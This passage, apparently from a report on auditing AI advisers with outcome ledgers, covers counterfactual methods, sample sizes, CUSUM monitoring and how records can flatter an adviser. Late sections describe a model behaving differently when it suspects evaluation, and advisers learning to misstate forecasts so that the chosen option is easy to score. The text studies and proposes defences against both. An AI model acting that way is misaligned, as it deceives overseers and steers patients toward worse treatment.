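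To test whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, but schools were advised to help the high-risk group first. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Five points is about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so the data are compatible with no benefit or with a very large one.

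This is a narrow version of comparing people with and without advice. It measures how getting one label instead of another affects students near the cut-off, but it can't show how schools would have done without the system.

Nobody can tell whether schools ignored the warnings or acted on them without success. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not systematically collect data on how schools responded. The entries therefore included the forecast and the outcome, but not the school's response.

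The scores also ranked students unfairly. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well using only data on schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts. They assume that help works about equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. A programme that works only for students who often miss class would still need individual data. But they are right to compare the system with a simpler alternative. If a ledger's benchmark is "no warnings at all", an elaborate model may get credit for results that could have been achieved with a list of struggling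 schools.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023 and told districts it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs.

### Comparing one place with a mix of others

When a government makes a single choice, the closest thing to a comparison group is often a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of places that did not adopt the policy. Analysts choose the weights so that, in the years before the policy, the mix matches the place that adopted it. In this invented example, a region follows an AI system's advice and introduces a hiring subsidy at the start of 2025.

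| Unemployment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the subsidy | 8.0% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Region A, no subsidy | 10.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Region B, no subsidy | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Mix: 60% A and 40% B | 8.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% |

The mix suggests that the subsidy lowered unemployment by 0.7 points, from the 7.8% it would otherwise have reached. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the advice look like a failure, because unemployment rose slightly after the subsidy began.

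Two years of matching figures could easily be a coincidence, so a real analysis needs a much longer history. Analysts can also repeat the calculation for each of the other regions as if it had adopted the subsidy. If there are 20 regions in total and the one with the subsidy shows the largest gap, there is still a one-in-20 chance of that happening by luck.

The method is harder to use when a government rejects the advice. The analyst then has to combine data from places that did what the AI system recommended, and there may be only one or two. The method also fails if the policy affects the places used for comparison. If the subsidy attracts employers from region A, unemployment there will rise and the policy will look better than it was.

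### Simulating an interest rate that nobody set

A central bank's decisions affect trade and investment in other countries, so no other country offers an unaffected comparison. Economists instead use a model to simulate what would have happened under a policy the bank did not follow. Suppose a bank keeps its interest rate at 3% for two years, while inflation is 4% in the first year and 3% in the second. An AI adviser had recommended a rule that sets the rate at 3% plus one percentage point for each point of inflation above the 2% target.

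Applying the rule to actual inflation gives rates of 5% and 4%. Those figures are too high, because higher rates would have reduced inflation, and the rule would then have given smaller increases.

The analyst therefore needs to estimate what happens when people learn at the start that rates will rise. These figures are invented:

| Announced at the start | Inflation in year 1 | Inflation in year 2 |
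|---|---|---|
| Rate one point higher in year 1 | −0.3 points | −0.2 points |
| Rate one point higher in year 2 | −0.1 points | −0.4 points |

The announcement of a rise in year 2 lowers inflation in year 1 because firms and households prepare for it. Let x be the extra interest in year 1 and y the extra in year 2. Under the rule, each must equal the amount by which inflation would still exceed 2%:

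x = 2 − 0.3x − 0.1y

y = 1 − 0.2x − 0.4y

The solution is x = 1.5 and y = 0.5. The bank would have set rates of 4.5% and 3.5%, and inflation would have been 3.5% and then 2.5%. Following the advice would have lowered inflation by half a point each year.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that simulations of this kind can mislead because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. A relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

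Suppose past data show that half of any excess inflation lasts into the following year. This may be partly because firms expect the central bank to tolerate it and raise their prices in advance. If the bank had been known for following a strict rule, perhaps only a fifth would have lasted. With inflation 1.5 points above target, a simulation based on the old figure would carry 0.75 points into the next year instead of 0.3, making the advice look less effective than it would have been.

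Economists can answer Lucas's objection, in principle, by modeling people's choices directly. They specify what households and firms want and know, then work out how those households and firms would behave under the new rule. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions about people's motives.

McKay and Wolf (2023) offer another reply in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* They show that, in a broad family of models, analysts can work out the results of a different rule from the effects of unexpected policy changes and of news about future changes under the actual rule. In the interest-rate example, which follows this logic, both increases are announced at the start to include the effect of expecting the second one.

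The method assumes that people respond in the same way to the interest rates they expect, whichever rule produces them. The models are also linear, so doubling a change doubles its effect, which is more plausible for a change of half a percentage point than for one of ten. Responses to news about rates several years ahead are also difficult to measure. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, describe the requirement as knowing how the model that generates the data responds to shocks, which is difficult to know for a real economy.

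The critique also matters less for small, temporary departures from normal policy. Raising the interest rate by an extra quarter of a point for three months would probably not change anyone's view of how the bank behaves. Ledger keepers can therefore be more confident in an estimate for one such decision than in an estimate for a rule followed over ten years. If reasonable models produce different estimates, the entry should show the whole range.

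### Forecasts for each option

Before a government decides, an adviser can forecast what will happen under each option. An AI system might estimate a 70% chance that inflation will exceed 3% next year if the central bank holds its interest rate, and a 45% chance if the bank raises the rate by one percentage point. The ledger's keepers can later check the forecast for the option the bank chose, but they can never check the forecast for the other option.

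Even a good record on chosen options may not carry over to rejected ones, because officials tend to choose an option when conditions suit it.

The wording of the question also matters. A forecaster might expect higher inflation if the bank raises its rate, on the assumption that it would do so only after seeing worrying figures. That forecast could be accurate without showing the effect of the rise. The question should therefore specify the same information for each option, for instance by having forecasters predict inflation if the bank held its rate and if it raised it, in both cases on the evidence already published.

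Someone who uses a language model to prepare policy advice should save these forecasts with the recommendation. The ledger should also keep each version of the text, because officials may rewrite the model's draft before a minister sees it. If a draft recommends a rise of one point, officials change it to half a point, and the minister approves a quarter, a ledger with only the first and last figures would not show who made which change. The benchmark is what officials recommended before they read the draft.

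A report may contain dozens of smaller predictions, such as next quarter's wage growth or the number of firms that will apply for a subsidy. Checking these can show, long before the main outcome is known, whether an adviser understands the subject, but it can't prove that the main recommendation was right.

### Why one score is not enough

The bail study could use a single measure because the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing and college admissions have several permitted goals, which makes their method hard to apply there. Child protection has the same difficulty. Haim and Vaithianathan describe agencies as caught between protecting children and preserving families. If the score counted only missed abuse, investigating everyone would score best.

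In the interest-rate example, suppose normal unemployment is 5%. It stayed there under the bank's actual policy but would have risen to 5.5% and then 6% under the AI adviser's rule. Economists often combine such results in a *loss function*, which adds up squared distances from each goal:

Loss = Σ [(inflation − 2)² + λ(unemployment − 5)²]

Here λ is the weight on unemployment. The actual policy has a loss of 4 + 1 = 5. The advised rule has a loss of 2.5 + 1.25λ, so it is better only if λ is below 2. McKay and Wolf's method can identify the best rule for a given loss function, but someone has to choose the function first, because data on inflation and unemployment cannot determine how much one matters relative to the other.

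The ledger can still report each outcome separately, with its margin of error, and state how much weight one outcome would need relative to the others for the verdict to change. A reader who cares mostly about inflation and one who cares mostly about jobs can then use the same entry. As with any entry, the keepers should choose the outcomes in advance. They should also show who gained and who lost, since an average can hide the fact that a policy helped homeowners at the expense of tenants.

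Sometimes it doesn't matter how the outcomes are weighted. In Colorado, access to the score reduced injuries without increasing the overall rate of investigation, and it narrowed the gap between Black children and others in how often low-risk families were investigated. Someone who cares about any of those outcomes has a reason to favour showing the score. A parent who objects to the county using old family records to score children could still oppose showing it, and the ledger would need to include that objection even though hospital records can't measure it.

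## Judging an adviser by its record

An overseer eventually has to use the entries to decide whether to extend, restrict or stop a system's use. The decision is easier to defend if the overseer sets the limits before seeing any results. A hospital might agree to extend its dosing software if the margin of error rules out a rise in treatment failures of more than half a percentage point, to switch it off for any kind of patient it harms, and to stop using it if failures clearly rise overall. If the results are too imprecise to justify any of these, the hospital keeps using the software as it does now and collects more data.

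### How many cases it takes

Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients when doctors don't see the advice. To compare them with an equally large group whose doctors do see it, an analyst needs this many cases in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. The 7.85 corresponds to a test at the 5% level with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it is real.

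| Fall in failures | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| From 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| From 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 |

The Nairobi trial of AI Consult, with fewer than 5,000 patients in each group, was far too small to detect the last of these.

Ruling out serious harm takes fewer cases than detecting a small benefit, so an overseer can often do it years earlier. If the software makes no difference, about 12,000 cases in each group give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of half a point.

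Recording benchmark decisions can also save a lot of time. Suppose doctors in both groups write down a plan first, and the software's advice differs from the plan in one case in five. If advice that agrees with the plan changes nothing, the whole effect comes from the other cases. A fall in the overall failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8% then means a fall from 2.0% to 1.0% among the disagreements, assuming these patients start with the same failure rate as the rest. The analyst needs 2,300 disagreements in each group, which takes about 12,000 cases per group instead of 73,000. This works only if the software also logs its advice in the group where doctors don't see it.

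### Rare disasters and slow results

If a system handles n cases without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 10,000 cases without a disaster, it could be 3 in 10,000. Showing that disasters happen less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases without one. Detecting that a system has doubled the rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million cases in each group being compared.

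Few organisations will ever have that many, so an overseer needs other evidence about disasters. The overseer can get some by investigating each disaster and near miss. If dosing software recommends ten times the right dose because it confused milligrams with micrograms, that single case justifies restricting it, since the same fault will recur whenever the same input does. The overseer can also have testers submit invented cases designed to provoke such mistakes, and put a hard limit on the doses the software can recommend.

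A hospital with 20,000 eligible patients a year would need more than seven years to collect two groups of 73,000. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, each version gets about 10,000 patients, enough to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.3%, but not a smaller one. If the outcome is one-year survival, the last results for each version arrive a year after it is replaced. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) lists such delays among the main obstacles to monitoring medical AI directly.

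### Carrying results over to a new version

The overseer then has to decide how much an old version's results count for a new one. Suppose the old version lowered the failure rate by 1.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, and early results show the new version raising it by 0.2, with a standard error of 0.9. If the effects of successive versions have typically differed by about 0.6 points, the old result has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67 as a prediction of the new version's effect. The analyst can then average the two results, weighting each by one over its squared standard error, with 0.67 as the standard error for the old result.

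| Approach | Estimated effect of the new version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start afresh | +0.2 | −1.6 to +2.0 |
| Allow for differences between versions | −0.6 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Pool everything | −0.9 | −1.4 to −0.3 |

Pooling everything would lead the overseer to conclude that the new version works, though its own results don't yet support that. Starting afresh discards information that is probably relevant, and a supplier could keep avoiding judgement by updating often. Allowing for differences is the best of the three if the ledger covers enough past versions to estimate how much they vary. With only two or three, the estimate of 0.6 is close to a guess, and the overseer should check how the answer changes with 0.3 and 1.2.

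The organisation can also run the new version on old cases. If it gives the same advice as the old version in 970 of 1,000 cases, the old record carries over fairly well to those 970, and reviewers can read the other 30. None of this helps much with rare disasters, because a new version can have a fault that no earlier one had. The count of cases without a disaster should therefore restart at zero after every substantial update.

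### A running alarm

Overseers will want to check results before the final count, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a system's advice has no effect and an analyst tests it at the 5% level ten times as data accumulate, there is a 19% chance that at least one test will be significant. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this problem because its designers choose how often it will raise a false alarm under continual checking.

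Suppose software advises a hospital on 100 cases a week. Two failures a week are acceptable, but the hospital wants to know quickly if the number rises to four.

1. The hospital picks a reference value between the two rates, here three failures a week.
2. Each week, it adds that week's failures to a running total and subtracts three.
3. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero, so that a long good spell can't hide a later decline.
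4. If the total reaches five, the alarm sounds and someone investigates.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

At the acceptable failure rate, five or more failures would occur in about one week in 19, so no single week in the table is alarming. The alarm sounds in week 7 because three bad weeks came in a row. With these settings, false alarms occur about once every 190 weeks on average, and a doubling of the failure rate triggers the alarm after about five weeks. A higher limit would mean fewer false alarms but slower detection.

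The alarm shows only that something has changed. The cause might be sicker patients or a new file format, like the one that broke the kidney-obstruction model.

Advice that prompts treatment makes the chart harder to use, because a treated patient's outcome no longer shows whether the forecast was right. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) designed a CUSUM chart that uses only patients who received standard care and tracks whether the relation between forecast and outcome has changed among them. They set the chart's alarm limit by simulating many records in which nothing changes and choosing a value that few of those records exceed. The method works if the records explain who got extra treatment, or if any bias from unrecorded reasons stays constant.

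The researchers then simulated doctors with different levels of trust in the model. At one extreme, treatment did not depend on the forecast. At the other, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, greater trust substantially delayed the alarm, because doctors had treated most of these patients and so removed them from the monitored group. Trust made little difference when the changes were largest at both ends of the scale, because many affected low-risk patients remained in the group.

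Retraining the model delayed alarms too. After a large change in patients' risks, the typical delay grew by 80 patients. After a small one, the alarm sounded less than half the time, often because the model had already corrected itself, which is a good outcome. In the simulations, the power to detect a decline in the model fell most, by 30%, when doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment changed at the same time. Feng and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely, but doctors who notice a model getting worse may well start relying more on their own impressions.

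A hospital that expects trouble among its highest-risk patients therefore can't rely on the untreated ones. It could randomly withhold the advice from some high-risk patients if an ethics committee agrees. There is little practical experience to go on. Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources on monitoring the performance of clinical AI, but only nine reported testing or using a method in practice. They also found one guideline, which gave few specifics.

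### Harm hidden in a good average

Results by type of case matter because advice that is good on average can be dangerous for a minority. In this invented example, each group has 10,000 patients.

| Failures | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Normal kidneys (9,500 patients) | 190 (2.0%) | 152 (1.6%) |
| Kidney failure (500 patients) | 20 (4.0%) | 40 (8.0%) |
| All patients | 210 (2.1%) | 192 (1.9%) |

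The better decision is to switch the software off for patients with kidney failure, which would cut total failures to 172. An overseer who saw only the last row might instead extend the software to more wards. If the advice doubles the risk for patients with kidney failure, a comparison of this size has about a 75% chance of detecting the increase.

Looking at many groups also produces false discoveries. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level and the advice affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will look significant. The keepers should name a few groups in advance, such as patients who clear the drug slowly or who were rare in the training data, and give a reason for each. An unexpected result in any other group is a reason to test that group on new cases. If the possible harm is serious, the overseer can suspend the advice for those patients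 in the meantime.

Some groups will be too small for any test. Results from fifty patients with a rare liver disease can't show whether the advice is safe for them, and the average result for other patients is weak evidence. Whether the software should advise on such patients depends on how good the usual care is and how easily a doctor could spot a mistake.

### How a record can flatter

A complete and accurate ledger can still make an adviser look better than it is if some of its advice is too vague to score. Suppose one adviser gives 100 recommendations, of which only 60 are specific enough to score, and 48 of those turn out well. Its success rate is 80%. A second adviser gives 100 specific recommendations, and 70 turn out well. If every unscorable recommendation counts as a failure, the first adviser's rate drops to 48%, while the second's stays at 70%. This is too harsh on the first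 adviser, but it shows that the ranking depends on advice that nobody could check.

An adviser can also *give advice only on easy cases*. One system advises on 200 cases out of 1,000 and is right in 95% of them, but users would have been right in 94% without it. Another advises on all 1,000 and is right in 80%, where users alone would have managed 70%. If users always followed the advice, the first system would add two correct decisions and the second would add 100. The overseer should therefore compare each system with the benchmark decisions for the same cases, and report how many cases it gave no advice on. Giving no advice can be the right choice when the system has nothing to add, so advising on few cases isn't a fault in itself.

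*Choosing the benchmark or the date afterwards* gives a worthless adviser many chances to look good. Five possible benchmarks and four possible dates make 20 comparisons. If these were independent, the adviser would have a 40% chance of looking significantly favourable in at least one. The sealed entry shows which comparison the keepers chose in advance. A reviewer can also calculate the other 19, and should be wary of a favourable result that appears in only one or two of the 20.

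*Dropped failures* are the hardest to spot, because the reader has to notice something missing. Suppose a ledger has 1,000 numbered entries, and 950 have outcomes, including 19 failures. The reported failure rate is 2.0%, but if the other 50 cases all failed, the true rate would be 6.9%. Staff should follow up a random sample of the 50 to see whether they differ from the rest.

A company can also leave whole ledgers out of its published record. If 64 advisers each guess at random whether a share will rise or fall in each of six months, on average one of them will be right all six times. A company that ran all 64 and published only that one would have a flawless record. To prevent this, an organisation can register every ledger with an outsider on the day the ledger starts and report on all of them, including those for versions of the adviser it later withdrew.

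A silent trial can make a model's advice look better than it is, because a model that suspects it is being tested may give more careful advice than real users will get. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. The size of any such effect is unclear. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic has published almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An organisation can look for a difference by comparing the model's advice on similar cases before and after launch.

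### Gaining by steering the choice

Scoring forecasts can encourage bad advice. Suppose a clinic has to choose between two treatments, and its adviser believes A has a 60% chance of working and B a 10% chance. The clinic asks for a forecast for each, picks the treatment with the higher one, and scores only that forecast, because it never sees whether the other would have worked. The score is the squared error, (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. An honest forecast of p has an expected error of p(1 − p).

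| | Honest adviser | Steering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 60% | 5% |
| Forecast for B | 10% | 10% |
| Clinic chooses | A | B |
| Expected error | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Chance that the treatment works | 60% | 10% |

The steering adviser gets the better score because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a treatment that works 60% of the time. Nobody receives treatment A, so nobody finds out that the 5% estimate was false, and the adviser looks well calibrated in the ledger.

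Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010 in work on decision markets, where traders forecast the results of each option and the most promising one is chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that is choosing between solar and wind power and pays traders for improving the market's forecasts. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader knows that solar's chance is one third. Correcting only that forecast would make the company choose wind, whose forecast was already right, so the trader would earn nothing. If the trader also claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, and the trader is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

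This can happen even with an AI system that doesn't want money, if developers train it on the ledger's scores or keep whichever version scores best. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated agents that learned how to report from the scores they received. In most runs, they reported much as they did under a scoring system that rewards honesty, but some learned to selectively understate an option's chances, as Othman and Sandholm's analysis predicted.

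### Giving every option a chance

The standard remedy is to give every option some chance of selection and divide each score by that chance. Suppose the clinic uses the treatment with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. When it uses the less promising treatment, it multiplies the squared error by ten. When it uses the other, it multiplies the error by 1/0.9. On average, the chance of selection cancels out:

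Expected score = 0.9 × (error for one treatment / 0.9) + 0.1 × (error for the other / 0.1) = sum of both errors

The adviser can no longer gain by changing which treatment the clinic picks. An honest adviser has a total expected error of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. One that steers the clinic away from treatment A by saying 5% has an expected error on A of 0.24 + (0.60 − 0.05)² = 0.54, and a total of 0.63. Random choice without the reweighting would still favor steering, because the honest adviser's expected error would be 0.225 and the steering adviser's would be 0.135.

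This is inverse probability weighting again, with probabilities that the clinic knows exactly.

The drawback is that the clinic must sometimes use a treatment it believes is worse. In one case in ten, a patient gets a 10% chance of recovery instead of 60%, which lowers the average from 60% to 55%. Choosing the worse treatment only one time in 100 would reduce the loss to half a percentage point, but each of those rare cases would then be weighted by 100, and an adviser's score would depend mostly on luck in a few of them. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker who wants to guarantee honest forecasts for every option must give each one some chance of being selected, however bad it looks.

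Choosing at random is acceptable when the options are about equally promising. No hospital should do it with a treatment it knows to be inferior, and a government can't set a ruinous interest rate to test its advisers. A randomised trial already gives each treatment a known chance of being chosen, so forecasts made before a trial are good ones to score.

### Asking for less

Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can avoid the random choice by asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts for every option. The decision maker rewards the expert so that the best option for one is also the best for the other. In the simplest case, the expert gets a fixed share of the benefit.

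Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study what happens if the expert also has to forecast the result of the recommended option. For a treatment that either works or doesn't, one suitable reward is:

Reward = result − (forecast − result)²

An expert who recommends a treatment with probability p of working, and forecasts p honestly, expects p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.36 for treatment A and 0.01 for treatment B, so the expert does best by recommending A and giving its true chance of working. Rewarding accuracy too heavily brings back the original problem. If the clinic multiplied the penalty for error by four, the expert would expect −0.36 from A and −0.26 from B, and would do better by recommending B, which rarely works.

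*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something the decision maker can observe no matter which option it chooses. For example, a clinic's advisers could forecast how an independent panel will rate each treatment plan. The clinic can then always choose the plan with the best forecast, but an adviser who knows the panel's prejudices will score better by predicting those prejudices than by predicting what happens to patients.

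None of these scores fixes a conflict of interest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that an expert who benefits from a particular decision has a reason to misreport unless the reward offsets that benefit. A bank that earns €500 when a customer buys its fund won't change its chatbot's instructions to improve a calibration score. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with tools like prediction markets as a hard problem. Organisations should be cautious about tying an adviser's rewards to any single score.

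### Scoring only the answers nobody read

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to stop a forecaster from gaining through the effects of its own forecasts. His *counterfactual oracle* is a system that answers questions but earns a score only when nobody reads the answer:

1. The system produces a forecast.
2. Software decides at random whether to hide it.
3. If the forecast is hidden, the keepers wait for the outcome and score it.
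4. If people see the forecast, they can act on it, but it earns no score.

Being self-fulfilling doesn't improve a forecast's score under this rule, because only hidden forecasts are scored and they can't influence outcomes. A ledger with a withheld-advice group can apply the rule if its keepers score and train the system only on the hidden cases. If the software hides one forecast in ten, 1,000 forecasts give 100 scores, so learning takes about ten times as long.

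Hiding the forecasts in some cases also helps with steering, because doctors then choose between treatments A and B without the adviser's influence. Nobody has to use a worse treatment on purpose. But forecasts for a treatment can't be scored if doctors never choose it unaided. And if doctors give B mainly to frail patients, an honest forecast for B may be too pessimistic for everyone else.

A forecast of what happens when nobody reads it is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show what will happen once people respond. Hiding forecasts also gives less protection if they leak, or if the answers people do see affect the hidden cases, as when drivers who follow a navigation app hold up those who don't.

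### What the owner risks

Even an honest ledger can be unwelcome to the organisation that pays for it. Lehner and Yeo partly explain why with invented figures for AI that helps doctors read cancer scans. Among 10,000 patients, the AI leads doctors to find 250 cancers they would have missed, and to miss 100 they would have found. Missed cancers usually prompt a review, so about 80 of those 100 cases become known. Hardly anyone reviews a correct diagnosis, so only two or three of the 250 successes do. In their calculation, the AI more than doubles the benefit from better diagnoses, but lawsuits and criticism leave the hospital slightly worse off than it would be without the AI.

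A ledger would correct some of this imbalance by recording the successes too. Lehner and Yeo make a similar point about replacing an algorithm that advises on parole. If only the new algorithm runs, the public will hear about crimes by people it helped to release, but not about crimes that the old one would have allowed. Running both reveals the mistakes of each.

But the ledger also creates evidence that would not otherwise exist. Suppose a doctor overrides a warning and the patient dies. The entry shows the warning, the time, the doctor's reason and an estimate that following the advice would have cut the risk of death from 12% to 8%. The family's lawyer may ask for the entry, and without a ledger, the hospital would have much less to hand over.

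The entry can't show whether following the advice would have prevented this patient's death. If those estimates are right and the advised treatment would have killed no one who otherwise survived, following the advice would have prevented about one in three such deaths. Reviewers who know that the patient died will also tend to find the warning more convincing than it was at the time. The hospital can reduce this bias by having them judge a mixture of overrides without knowing how the patients fared.

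Owners may react by stopping the record, leaving out the estimates, or telling staff to follow every recommendation. The last is the most dangerous, because it would discourage refusals like Adam Hart's in Henderson. An overseer can make the ledger a condition of using the system, so that no one gains by keeping poor records. The overseer can also have someone outside the organisation hold a copy.

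Deciding who should be able to use the entries is harder. Keeping them out of lawsuits would encourage staff to give frank reasons for overrides, but it could deny an injured patient the best evidence of what went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to protect reviewers' opinions and the estimates, which describe groups of patients, while giving patients the facts of their own case, including any warning their doctor saw. Whether a hospital can promise this depends on local law, so it should check before making the first entry.
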